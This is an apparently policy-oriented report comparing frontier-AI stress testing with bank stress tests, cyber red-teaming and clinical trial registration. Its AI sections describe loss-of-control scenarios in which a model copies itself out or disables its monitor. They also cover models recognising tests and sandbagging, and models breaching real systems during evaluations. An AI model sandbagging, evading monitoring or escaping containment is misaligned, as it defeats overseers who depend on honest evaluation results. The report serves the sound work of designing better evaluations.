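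Banks had considered suing as early as 2016, and in 2023 two trade associations formally asked the Federal Reserve to open its models to public comment. The Federal Reserve announced in December 2024 that it would revise the test, and groups representing the big banks sued it that month. In October 2025 it conceded most of their demands. The Federal Reserve (2025) proposed to publish each model's equations, variables, coefficients, assumptions and limitations, along with the alternatives that staff had considered. It also asked for comments on the 2026 scenario and changed parts of it in response, according to *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*.

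The final rules of September 2026 make this permanent. 鲍 reports that the public can now comment every year on the scenarios and on any major change to the models. Regulators will not start averaging results over two years until 2028, so that the averages use only models that have been through public comment.

Michael Barr cast the only vote against the rules. Barr (2025) had predicted in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* that publication would lead to less cautious models and help banks game the test, which would become an "ossified exercise" offering "illusory comfort". A few months later, Barr (2026) cited the freeze on capital requirements in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* as proof that the test was already stagnating. The freeze came during the first round of consultation and may not be repeated, but Tarullo estimates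 that public comment takes at least six months for any rule that attracts much interest. A flaw that staff discover in the spring will therefore probably still be in the model when the results come out in June.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac provide the best available evidence on the effects of publishing a stress test. The law required OFHEO to give enough detail for anyone with the right data to run the test, and the agency published every equation and parameter. Any significant change would then have meant another round of public comment and a fight with two powerful companies. In *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure*, an earlier version of their paper, Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2013) also argued that publication let the companies take risks the model missed, such as lending to people with poor credit histories.

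Their data support the claim about gaming less well than the claim about stagnation. The credit scores of new borrowers fell only slightly during the boom, and adding credit scores and paperwork to the model did little to improve its forecasts. The failure to update the model clearly did great damage, but publication may not have been the main reason for that failure. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac spent $172 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007, and OFHEO depended on Congress for its annual budget. After OFHEO investigated Fannie Mae's accounts, a provision in the agency's initial 2005 budget withheld money until it replaced its director. The Federal Reserve funds itself and has far more power over the firms it supervises than OFHEO had, so it should find it easier to keep a published model up to date, provided it is willing to do so.

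Secrecy also has drawbacks. Hrung and Rothenberg report that the Swiss regulator published neither the scenarios nor the results of its stress tests for UBS and Credit Suisse. Shortly before Credit Suisse collapsed in 2023, the regulator announced that the bank met its capital and liquidity requirements, and outsiders had no test results to check this against. This is a good argument for publishing results, but it doesn't show that a regulator should also publish its models. For years the Federal Reserve published results without publishing its models.

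### Have banks gamed the test?

Gaming has arguably been limited. Tested banks have added real equity since 2009, which they could not have done by shuffling loans. The Federal Reserve has also closed some loopholes. In the early years, a bank could improve its result by projecting that it would shrink during the hypothetical recession, until the Federal Reserve disallowed this in 2014.

Banks still have some opportunities to game the test. One is window dressing, which means improving the figures only for the day the regulator measures them. Many European banks do this under a different rule, by cutting their short-term lending in the last days of a quarter and expanding it again soon afterwards. A stress test also starts from the balance sheet on a known date, so a bank could sell risky assets shortly before and buy them back later. The rules also let banks with $100 billion to $250 billion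 in assets choose whether to take the test in odd years, though they must take it in even ones. Such a bank can volunteer if it expects a better result, and so escape a high buffer early, or wait if it expects a worse one.

Tarullo is more worried about how predictable the test has become. Because the Federal Reserve published each bank's projected losses by type of asset, banks could learn a little more about the models every year. The Federal Reserve released further details between 2018 and 2021, and Tarullo thinks banks can probably now reconstruct much of the model. The scenario also changed little from year to year, and the Federal Reserve seems to have dropped a plan to model what happens when many banks sell assets at once. Tarullo admits that he is partly speculating about the causes. If he is right about the models, full publication gives the big banks less new information than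 Barr fears and mostly helps everyone else.

A 2017 working paper from the Office of Financial Research, part of the US Treasury, compared the moderate and severe recession scenarios the Federal Reserve ran at the time. It found that a bank's loan losses in one predicted its losses in the other almost perfectly. A second scenario that adds so little information is a poor check on unusual risks, and banks can prepare for such a test without preparing for much else. But the finding doesn't prove that any bank has exploited this predictability.

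Ben Bernanke warned in 2013 of a "model monoculture", in which banks copy the Federal Reserve's models instead of building ones that suit their own risks, and so all overlook the same dangers. The requirement that banks run their own tests was meant to prevent this. William Dudley, then head of the New York Fed, compared a bank that only followed the regulator's instructions to a child whose parent solves all her homework problems. An AI developer that knows the test questions in advance raises a similar doubt. The requirement originally covered every bank with more than $10 billion in assets. According to *DFAST monoculture is its own test*, an opinion article in Risk.net, only the eight most systemically important banks must now run their own tests every year, and most banks below $250 billion are exempt. The article concedes that greater openness may not make banks complacent, but says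 outsiders might be unable to tell if it did. Banks have a clear incentive to copy the Fed's models, but nobody has shown how many have done so.

Several critics would rather separate the test from capital requirements. Barr called for this in September 2025, Banking Dive reported. Tarullo reluctantly leans the same way, with higher fixed requirements to make up the difference. Banks would then have less to gain from gaming the test or fighting every change to it, and supervisors could try stranger scenarios. But senior people at the banks and the Federal Reserve would probably give the test less attention.

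### Climate stress tests

Central banks have already tried this kind of test on climate change. The Bank of England began one in 2021 with the largest British banks and insurers, and the Federal Reserve ran a pilot in 2023 with six of the largest American banks. Banks can base recession models on decades of loan defaults, but they have no records of how borrowers fare when governments suddenly make carbon emissions very expensive.

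The Bank of England wrote three 30-year scenarios, in which governments act early on climate change, act late or do nothing more, and asked firms to estimate their own losses. For large corporate loans, banks had to assess customers individually because past averages were of little use. The Federal Reserve asked banks to consider a ten-year shift to cleaner energy and, separately, a severe hurricane in the Northeast. The banks often relied on data and models from outside vendors, and many had trouble finding basic facts such as how well the buildings behind their loans were insured.

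In 2022 the Bank of England reported that climate costs could reduce firms' profits by around 10 to 15% a year on average, although estimates varied widely between firms. Both central banks had said from the start that the results would not set capital requirements. A capital buffer has to cover about two years of losses, while over 30 years a bank can replace nearly all its loans. The Bank of England nevertheless told firms to assume that their balance sheets stayed the same, a simplification much like OFHEO's. Basing capital requirements on the estimates would also have rewarded banks for using optimistic models, because supervisors had little past data to check the estimates against and could not easily tell whether a bank's low projected losses came from safer customers or just from its model.

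## Stress tests for frontier AI models

Supervisors who stress-tested banks for climate risk had almost no record of past losses. Testers of frontier models have the same problem, and they must also decide what counts as a loss and what could serve as the equivalent of capital.

### Translating the bank test

A stress test for a frontier model would replace the recession scenario with a case of misuse or loss of control. Misuse might involve criminals using the model to break into a hospital's network. Loss of control means that the model acts against its developer's wishes, perhaps by copying itself to outside computers or switching off the software that monitors it. An estimate of the harm would replace the model of a bank's losses. The closest equivalent to a bank's capital is the developer's protection against that harm, including safeguards that block dangerous requests and the capacity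 to respond when they fail, such as staff who can close an attacker's account within minutes.

Some of the numbers for such a calculation exist. OpenAI tested how often its models refuse requests designed to trick them into helping with cyberattacks. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of them, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Suppose criminals send each model 1,000 such requests, a tenth of the answers lead to a successful attack, and each attack does $2 million of damage. Sol would answer 410 requests, leading to $82 million of damage, and Astra would answer 85, leading to $17 million. But Astra is also more capable at hacking. If half of its answers led to a successful attack, the damage would be $85 million, slightly more than with Sol despite the stronger safeguards.

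Only the refusal rates in this example are real. Serious AI incidents are few and often involve models that developers have since replaced. OFHEO's mortgage default rates took years to go out of date, but an estimate of what AI hackers can do might be out of date within six months. AI losses also have no common unit. A bank's losses are all measured in dollars, but an AI scenario might end in stolen data, deaths or a model that nobody can switch off, and people disagree about how to weigh these outcomes against each other.

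Bank capital also has no close equivalent among AI safeguards. A dollar of equity absorbs a dollar of loss whether the loss comes from mortgages or a rogue trader. A filter that blocks instructions for making a weapon does nothing if a thief copies the model, so a developer can't add its safeguards into one total. Losses use up equity gradually, but a safeguard can fail all at once when somebody finds a way around it and shares the method.

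AI developers have no common unit on which to base an agreed ratio, so they write their own thresholds. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Words like "many" and "hardened" leave a lot to the company's judgement, and the company can change the definition, whereas a bank can't change its 4.5% minimum capital ratio.

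### Hired attackers in live bank systems

Banks also undergo a test that is better suited to AI, because it checks their defences against an intelligent attacker. The Bank of England launched this test, called CBEST, in 2014. The bank and its supervisors first agree on which services matter most, such as payments. A specialist firm then studies who would want to attack the bank and how. Hired attackers try those methods on the bank's live systems over several weeks. Only a small group inside the bank knows about the test, so the security staff react as they would to a real break-in. The group can stop the attack if it endangers the bank's services. Afterwards, the bank plans how to fix the weaknesses, and supervisors track its progress.

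The European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required the most important financial firms to undergo such tests, normally at least once every three years.

CBEST and TIBER produce a list of weaknesses and a record of how quickly staff noticed the intruders, without needing a unit of loss or a pass mark. They use research on current attackers instead of a loss history. But nobody can rank banks by the results, because they depend on how good the hired team was. Supervisors also keep each bank's results confidential, because a published list of weaknesses would help real criminals.

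In a stress test, a frontier model can be the target, with hired attackers trying to defeat its safeguards or steal it from its developer, or it can play the attacker. Letting a model attack live systems would be reckless, so testers build imitation networks, known as cyber ranges. These don't always contain the model. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that over the summer of 2026 models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. Unlike a bank's recession scenario, which can't cause a recession, a badly contained test of an AI hacker can cause a real break-in.

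### The UK institute's hardest simulated network

The most demanding public test of this kind so far is Zero Energy, a range that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, helped review the design. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier range, The Last Ones, which imitates a small, weakly defended company. Zero Energy has stronger defences, and its builders did not plant a way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

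*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the test network, which belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has three separately administered parts, for corporate business, network management, and research. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and software monitors each machine for malicious activity. The model started on a computer with hacking tools and a connection to the network, but no login details. It had to recover the scrambled password of the main administrator account in the research part, which would give it control of the Windows systems there. It was given this objective and no other help.

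AISI announced the results on December 1, 2026.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra completed the fastest run in 5 hours and 18 minutes, at a cost of about $50 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to remain unbeaten for much longer. The models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, ran experiments on them and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. AISI said the results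 support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical".

Several features of the test made the attack easier than it would be against a well-run company. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could get them to do. The network had no security staff, human or AI, to respond to an alarm. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15 hours, and a real team would have had that long to notice it. AISI had also turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects login secrets, because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates.

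The test network also had a misconfigured router, which let the model disguise its connections as coming from inside the network. It could then reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines that face the outside world. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well the models would have done against that outer layer. They still had to defeat the hardened services behind it, which GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

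Other features may have made the task harder than many real break-ins. The imitation company had no careless employees and none of the forgotten old machines that attackers often exploit. It ran entirely on its own premises, whereas most organisations rely on cloud services, and it's unclear whether this difference would help or hinder a model. AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker, though many criminals would use them that way.

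Real attacks currently look quite different. In November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, but none exploited new weaknesses, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Many of the attackers used cheap open models, which anyone can download. Zero Energy is therefore better evidence of what attackers may soon be able to do than of what they do now. The Decoder reports that AISI estimates open models trail the best closed ones by about seven months on its ranges, although AISI considers this weaker evidence than its results on shorter tasks. If the gap holds, attackers could have an open model as good as GPT-6.2 Astra by the middle of 2027, and they could remove its safeguards themselves. The absence of safeguards, which made AISI's test look unrealistic, would then be normal.

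### How much a number of runs can prove

Suppose a tester runs a model 60 times on a dangerous task and it never succeeds. If the true success rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no success in *n* runs is:

**(1 − p)ⁿ**

If the true success rate is 5%, the chance of 60 failures in a row is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. Sixty failures are therefore just enough to rule out a rate of 5% at the usual 95% confidence, but not a rate of 4.8%. The upper limit on the rate is roughly three divided by the number of runs, here 3/60, or 5%. To rule out a rate of 1%, a tester needs about 300 runs without a success, and to rule out 0.1%, about 3,000. At $168 a run, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra, those tests would cost roughly $50,000 and $500,000. The expense would be minor for a large developer but might be significant for a small independent evaluator.

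Even a low success rate for attacks matters because attackers can try again. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A bank may face one severe recession in a decade, whereas people can try to misuse a popular model thousands of times a day.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is often false. Astra's refusal rate of 91.5% could mean that each trick has an 8.5% chance of working on each attempt. At least one of ten attempts would then succeed about 59% of the time. Or it could mean that 8.5% of the tricks always work and the rest never do. Repeating a failed trick would then be useless, but an attacker who found one that works, or read about it online, would succeed every time. A developer can tell these cases apart by running each trick repeatedly, and the two call for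 different remedies.

Twelve successes in twelve runs imply a true success rate of at least 78% at 95% confidence, but only for Zero Energy, because every run used the same network with the same faulty router. The runs are good evidence about the model's performance on that network, but they are a sample of one for networks in general. A bank stress test with a single scenario has the same limitation.

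Small samples also make it hard to compare models. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version. If the two versions were equally good and the nine successes fell at random among the 20 attempts, the newer version would still get six or more of them about 18% of the time. The newer version also solved a second range that no model had solved before, which is better evidence of progress than the change from three to six.

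### Tools, budget and effort

A model can't attack a network by itself. It needs software, which developers call scaffolding, to run its commands, return the results and keep notes when the job gets too long for it to remember. AISI acknowledged that models could do better than they did in its tests if they had better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a human guiding them. It also said that its study of open models might slightly underestimate them because it had not tuned the set-up for each one. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* describes a more striking case, although Booz Allen's report was partly a sales pitch.

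The choice of task matters as much. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found only a modest difference between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on individual network attack tasks, with average success rates of 100% and 94%. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every attempt and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. One reason may be that errors accumulate over a long attack. A model that gets each step right 94% of the time and can't recover from a mistake would complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones only 14% of the time. At 99% per step, it would complete them 72% of the time. This is only an illustration, since the real steps differ in difficulty and models do recover from mistakes, but it shows how a test of short tasks can hide a large difference in what two models can do.

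Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, also concluded that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". But the same model broke into Zero Energy, which AISI calls hardened, in every completed run. Both findings can be correct, because each evaluator chose its own targets and there is no standard for how secure a "hardened" target must be. The Federal Reserve avoids this problem by applying the same scenario and models to all the banks it tests.

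A model's failure at a test task is harder to interpret than its success. If a model breaks into a computer system, the tester knows it can do so under those conditions. If it doesn't, it may lack the skill, or it may have had poor scaffolding or too small a budget. A developer that would rather not discover a dangerous ability could avoid finding it by stopping the test early. The rules for an AI stress test would therefore need to specify the scenario, how much computing the model gets, which tools it can use, and how long skilled people must spend trying to make it succeed. Testers would also have to report the runs they abandoned.

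### Models that recognise a test

Unlike the mortgages in a Federal Reserve stress test, a frontier model may well recognise that it is being tested. Tests often feature a fictional company with a tidy network, an unusually clear objective and no real people going about their work. Models' training data also includes a great deal of writing about AI evaluations. Researchers at several organisations have seen models remark in their written reasoning that they are probably being tested, and have found cases where this changed what the models did. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, cites experiments from 2024 in which models could sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on evaluations they recognised.

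The effect of a model suspecting that it is being tested depends on what the test measures. A model can deliberately fail a test of ability, but it can't pass without the skill. GPT-6.2 Astra's success on Zero Energy therefore shows that it had the skills required, whether or not it knew the network was an imitation, although it might have refused to attack a real company. In a test of behaviour, a good result is worth little if the model behaved well because it suspected a test, since it could behave worse with real users. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests in this way, using software that detected laboratory conditions and cut pollution only under those conditions.

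Testers can make a test harder to recognise by making it more realistic or by copying tasks from real use. They can also check the model's reasoning for signs that it is treating the task as a possible test, but the written reasoning may not show this. CBEST avoids the equivalent problem with bank staff by attacking live systems without telling the staff. A developer could similarly mix test cases into a model's ordinary work inside the company. To do the same, an outside evaluator would need much deeper access than a public product gives.

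### Buffers for the whole sector

Mehta proposes to fill the gap left by the missing capital ratio with three new measures, borrowing from Basel III, the international bank rules that followed the 2008 crisis. They would apply to models that developers use internally, which are often more advanced than the ones they sell. The main measure is an estimate of how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

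**Effective compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach**

Autonomy and reach are scores between 0 and 1. The most autonomous model in the industry scores 1 for autonomy, and the most widely deployed scores 1 for reach.

Mehta's second measure counts the hours experts have spent attacking the model, with more weight for independent testers and those with deeper access. On Mehta's illustrative weights, 1,000 hours by a fully independent team count as 1,000 if the team can examine the model's internals, but as 200 if it can use only the public interface. The third measure is a score for how consistently the model follows its safety rules under pressure. A model with high compute-at-risk, few weighted hours or a poor consistency score would need a larger buffer. This means more testing and independent audits, and limits on the tools and networks the model can use.

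The strongest part of the proposal concerns risks that build up across companies. A government coordinator would collect reports from all the developers and look for patterns, such as the same trick defeating the safeguards of two companies' models within a short period. No single company could see such a pattern, nor would testing one model at a time reveal it. Requirements would also tighten for everyone when capabilities surged across the industry, much as the Federal Reserve's stress-test scenario gets harder when the economy is strong.

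The main formula is flawed for this purpose because it scores each model against the current leader. Suppose a model has 100 units of training compute, an autonomy score of 1 and a reach of 0.5, which gives it a compute-at-risk of 50. A rival then builds a model twice as autonomous. The first model's autonomy score falls to 0.5 and its compute-at-risk to 25, though it is as dangerous as before. If every company's models became twice as autonomous at the same time, no score would change, even though the system is meant to detect this kind of shared build-up. Mehta would also track benchmark trends and the results of dangerous-capability tests, which should catch some of it. An absolute scale for autonomy would be better, but it may be hard to agree on one.

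Mehta expects developers to game the measures. Hours of testing look especially easy to inflate, since an hour in which a tester finds nothing counts as much as one in which they find a serious flaw. Mehta's remedy again draws on bank regulation. Under the latest Basel rules, a bank that calculates its own risk weights can't bring its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard method would give. AI developers would have to publish a score from a standard table beside their own, so that outsiders could see the difference.

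Mehta acknowledges that AI developers differ from banks in ways that weaken the comparison. A developer has no balance sheet of capabilities for an auditor to check, and no market continually reprices its risk. Its models' capabilities can change within weeks, and there is no equivalent of a lender of last resort to step in once a dangerous model has spread. Mehta also acknowledges the objection that the scheme might import "the appearance of rigour" without the conditions that make bank ratios work, and replies that pilot exercises are meant to calibrate the measures and, if necessary, refute them. That is sensible, because nobody has yet shown that developers with larger buffers have fewer serious incidents. Making the buffers binding now would be premature. The shared reporting could start without them, but the pilot would be voluntary because the American agencies Mehta has in mind have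 no power to demand reports.

### One test for the models banks use

Harriet Rees, chief information officer of Starling Bank and the government's AI champion for financial services, has reportedly proposed a common test for the general-purpose models that British banks use. According to The Global Treasurer, about 75% of UK financial firms now use AI, much of it built on models from American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Each bank has to examine the same models itself. Under the proposal, an independent body would check once that a model meets a baseline British standard, and AISI is the favourite to do it.

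Testing by AISI would save effort, and a small bank could never examine a frontier model as thoroughly. AISI could also put the same questions to every developer, which would give banks comparable results. But many of the failures that worry bank regulators arise from how a bank uses a model. The Global Treasurer gives the example of postcodes that stand in for ethnicity, so that people of colour pay more or are turned away. Whether that happens depends on the bank's data and the decision it uses the model to make. A common test could more easily measure a model's tendency to invent facts, which has led compliance systems to report sanctions violations that never took place, but the rate would vary with the documents and instructions the bank supplied. Banks would still have to test their own applications, and they might do less of it if the underlying model were certified.

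The proposal could also worsen a risk it is meant to address, that many banks will rely on the same flawed model. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has warned that those banks could then make the same mistake at once and destabilise markets. A common test would let the regulator find such a flaw before the banks did. But if only three or four models passed, banks would probably choose from those, and any flaw the test missed would affect more banks. AISI could reduce this danger by publishing detailed results instead of a simple pass, and by changing the test regularly. The Bank of England would also need to know which banks use which models, so that it could warn the affected banks when somebody discovered a flaw.

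## Clinical trial registration and mandatory reporting of results

An AI tester who leaves out the runs that went badly can make a model look safer than it is, and readers cannot tell. Medical researchers could do the same for decades. A drug company could run five trials and publish the best two, or measure ten things in one trial and write up the one that improved. Journals and lawmakers introduced registration and mandatory reporting of results to stop both practices.

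### Missing trials and switched outcomes

Publication bias is the tendency for trials with good results to reach journals more often than trials with bad ones. Suppose 40 research groups each test the same useless drug, and each trial has a 5% chance of showing a benefit by luck. About two of the trials will show one. If only those two appear in journals, doctors will read about a drug that worked in every published trial, even though nobody faked any data.

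Outcome switching happens within a single trial. Researchers might plan to judge a heart drug by the number of deaths, find no difference, and then present a fall in chest pain as their main result. By the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing any one test by luck. If the researchers test ten independent outcomes, the chance of at least one false success is:

**1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40, or 40%**

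If a treatment has no effect and a trial tests 20 independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of showing a false benefit, the chance of at least one false benefit is 64%. The real risk is often lower because outcomes tend to be correlated (a patient who has a heart attack is also more likely to die). Many trials also use a two-sided test, which splits the 5% between apparent benefit and apparent harm, so ten independent outcomes produce a false benefit about 22% of the time. But researchers can also choose between time points, groups of patients and ways of combining outcomes, which raises the risk. Naming a primary outcome in advance keeps the chance of a fluke in the main result at 5%.

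Study 329 was one of the trials behind New York's lawsuit against GlaxoSmithKline. *Clinical trials and drug promotion* (Jureidini, McHenry and Mansfield, 2008) reconstructs it. The trial's plan named two primary and six secondary outcomes, and paroxetine did no better than a placebo on any of them. The researchers also tested at least 19 other outcomes. Paroxetine did better than the placebo on four of the 27 known outcomes, and the journal article described it as effective.

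### How the rules work

The American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, mainly to help seriously ill patients find trials they could join. Since 2005, members of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors have required researchers to register a trial before enrolling the first participant if they want to publish it, according to *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?* This gives university scientists, whose careers depend on publishing, a strong reason to register, but it matters much less to a company that would rather not publish a bad result.

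The 2007 US law closed that gap by making sponsors report results whether or not they publish an article. A sponsor is the company, university or agency responsible for a trial. It must register the trial within 21 days of enrolling the first participant, slightly later than the journals require. The entry sets out the trial's purpose and design, who can take part, and the primary and secondary outcomes. The registry also keeps earlier versions of each entry, so if a sponsor changes the primary outcome, there is a dated record of the change.

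Results are due one year after the primary completion date, when researchers collect the last data on the primary outcome. The sponsor fills in tables showing how many people took part, how they did on each outcome, and what side effects and deaths occurred. According to Relias Media's *Highlights from Final Rule on Clinical Trial Results Submissions*, the sponsor must also supply the full trial protocol and statistical analysis plan. Outsiders can use the statistical plan to check whether the researchers analysed the data as they had intended.

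Sponsors can get more time to report results. The National Library of Medicine, which runs the registry, allows a delay if the FDA had not approved the product for any use when the trial finished and the sponsor is still developing it. A company seeking approval for a new use of an existing drug can also certify a delay. These delays generally last up to two years, and sponsors can request an extension for good cause or a complete waiver. A delay does little harm if doctors can't yet prescribe the drug, but it is harder to defend for a new use of an approved drug, because American doctors may already be prescribing it for that purpose.

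The law leaves out most medical research, including the earliest drug trials, trials of behavioural treatments and studies that only observe patients. According to Califf, Cutler and colleagues (2025), in *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*, it covers under 15% of registered studies that began between 2017 and early 2023. Robert Califf, who had recently led the FDA, and his colleagues ask universities and companies to report the rest voluntarily. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found 1,468 completed trials with no results on the American registry in October 2020, and counted only four that US law clearly required the universities to report. A court ruling that year extended the law to older trials, so the number they were required to report was probably higher.

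A sponsor that breaks the law faces a fine of up to $10,000, plus up to $10,000 a day if it still hasn't reported 30 days after a formal notice. Adjusted for inflation, both maximums are now $15,107, according to the US health department's rule *Annual Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment* (2026). At the maximum rate, a year's delay after the 30 days would cost about $5.5 million per trial.

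The European Union has had similar rules since 2022, with its own registry, the Clinical Trials Information System (CTIS). The deadlines below come from a letter that Health Action International (2026), a campaign group, and other health organisations sent to European regulators.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| **Main coverage** | Drug and device trials after the earliest stage | Drug trials after the earliest stage |
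| **Registration** | Within 21 days of the first enrolment | Through the application for permission to run the trial |
| **Results due** | One year after the last data on the primary outcome | One year after the trial ends, or six months for trials in children |
| **Summary for lay readers** | Not required | Required |
| **Enforcement** | The FDA | National regulators |
| **Largest fines** | $15,107 a day after a notice and 30 days' grace | Vary by country, up to €250,000 |

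European registration is harder to avoid, because a sponsor can't get permission for a drug trial without using CTIS. But the European deadline can fall later than the American one, since sponsors may follow patients for years after collecting the data for the primary outcome. Enforcement is also more divided. The European Medicines Agency maintains the registry, while each country supervises the trials on its own territory, according to the agency's *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026). The figure of €250,000 comes from Health Action International's *Clinical Trial Regulation in Europe* (2022), which covered seven countries.

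### What the FDA saw and what doctors read

A company that wants approval for a drug has to give the FDA its trial plans and results, including those from trials that failed. Erick Turner, a psychiatrist and former FDA drug reviewer, and his colleagues used these files in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008). They searched for a journal article on each of 74 trials, which covered 12 antidepressants and 12,564 patients.

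| The FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive despite the verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

The FDA counted 51% of the trials as positive, compared with 94% in the journals. The published articles also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the FDA's data did. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had withheld the missing trials or journals had rejected them, but a doctor would have been equally misled either way. Each drug still beat a placebo when the researchers combined its trials from the FDA's files, so they did not show that the drugs were useless.

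*Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* similarly compared trials of psychiatric and neurological drugs from before and after the 2007 law. Of the earlier trials, 29 lacked a positive result, and 17 of those were unpublished or published with a misleading interpretation. Of the trials the law covered, six lacked a positive result. Journals published all six, one with a misleading interpretation. Six is a small number, but if the earlier rate of 17 in 29 had continued, there would have been only about a 5% chance that at most one of the six would be unpublished or misleadingly published. Sponsors also registered all 41 of the later trials and posted results for every one, up from 10% before the law.

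These are very good figures, but every trial in the sample supported a drug that won approval. Companies in that position are under close FDA scrutiny and have a product to sell. The sample can't show what happened to trials of drugs that companies gave up on.

### Heart trials before and after 2000

The most striking evidence for registration comes from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015), which examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials were registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

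Publication bias can't explain the drop, because nearly all trials of this size reach a journal. Kaplan and Irvin also found that 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo, so the drop wasn't caused by a shift to comparing drugs with existing treatments, which are harder to beat. Drug companies helped pay for almost all of the later trials or donated the drugs, which should, if anything, have made positive results more likely.

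The best argument that registration mattered is that 12 of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers had been free to choose the main result afterwards, they could have claimed success in close to half of the trials, not far from the old rate of 57%.

But other things also changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin concede that ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for new treatments to help. The NHLBI was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. The easy discoveries may also have already been made. Kaplan and Irvin doubt this because the FDA had already approved the treatments, but approval for one purpose doesn't show that a drug will prevent heart attacks.

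Another possible explanation is that earlier trials often measured something easier to change than deaths or heart attacks, such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery. Kaplan and Irvin list every trial's primary outcome, which allows a rough sorting. Ten of the 17 early successes were on such intermediate measures. Among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, about seven of 14 succeeded before 2000 and one of 21 afterwards. That drop is just as steep as the overall one, so the choice of measure doesn't explain the decline.

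The timing of registration is a bigger problem for the study. Eighteen of the 25 later trials received their first funding before ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so most had probably enrolled patients before registration there was possible. Registration may still have constrained the researchers before they analysed the data, but it wasn't the advance commitment that the term suggests. And because every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, the study can't separate the effect of registration from that of the period. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that they can't show causation. Success is also uncommon in very large trials generally. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* examined 120 and found that 33 significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. Registration probably explains part of the fall from 57% to 8%, but how much is unknown.

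### Outcome switching after registration

Registration exposes outcome switching only if somebody compares the registered plan with the published article. Ben Goldacre and colleagues did this in *COMPare* (2019) for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks. On average, the articles correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary outcomes specified in advance. They also included an average of about five new outcomes each without identifying them as new. Goldacre's team found problems serious enough for a correction letter in 58 of the trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

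All five journals belonged to the editors' committee or had endorsed a standard against undeclared outcome switching, so the rules were already in place. Their editors were more reliable at checking that a trial was registered than at checking that the article matched the registration.

Results can also differ between the registry and the journal. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, found at least one discrepancy in 74% of the late-stage trials they examined, which were published in high-impact journals in 2016 and 2017. A discrepancy may be as small as a different count of participants, so this doesn't mean that three quarters of the trials were misleading. But a reader who finds two versions of a result often can't tell which is right.

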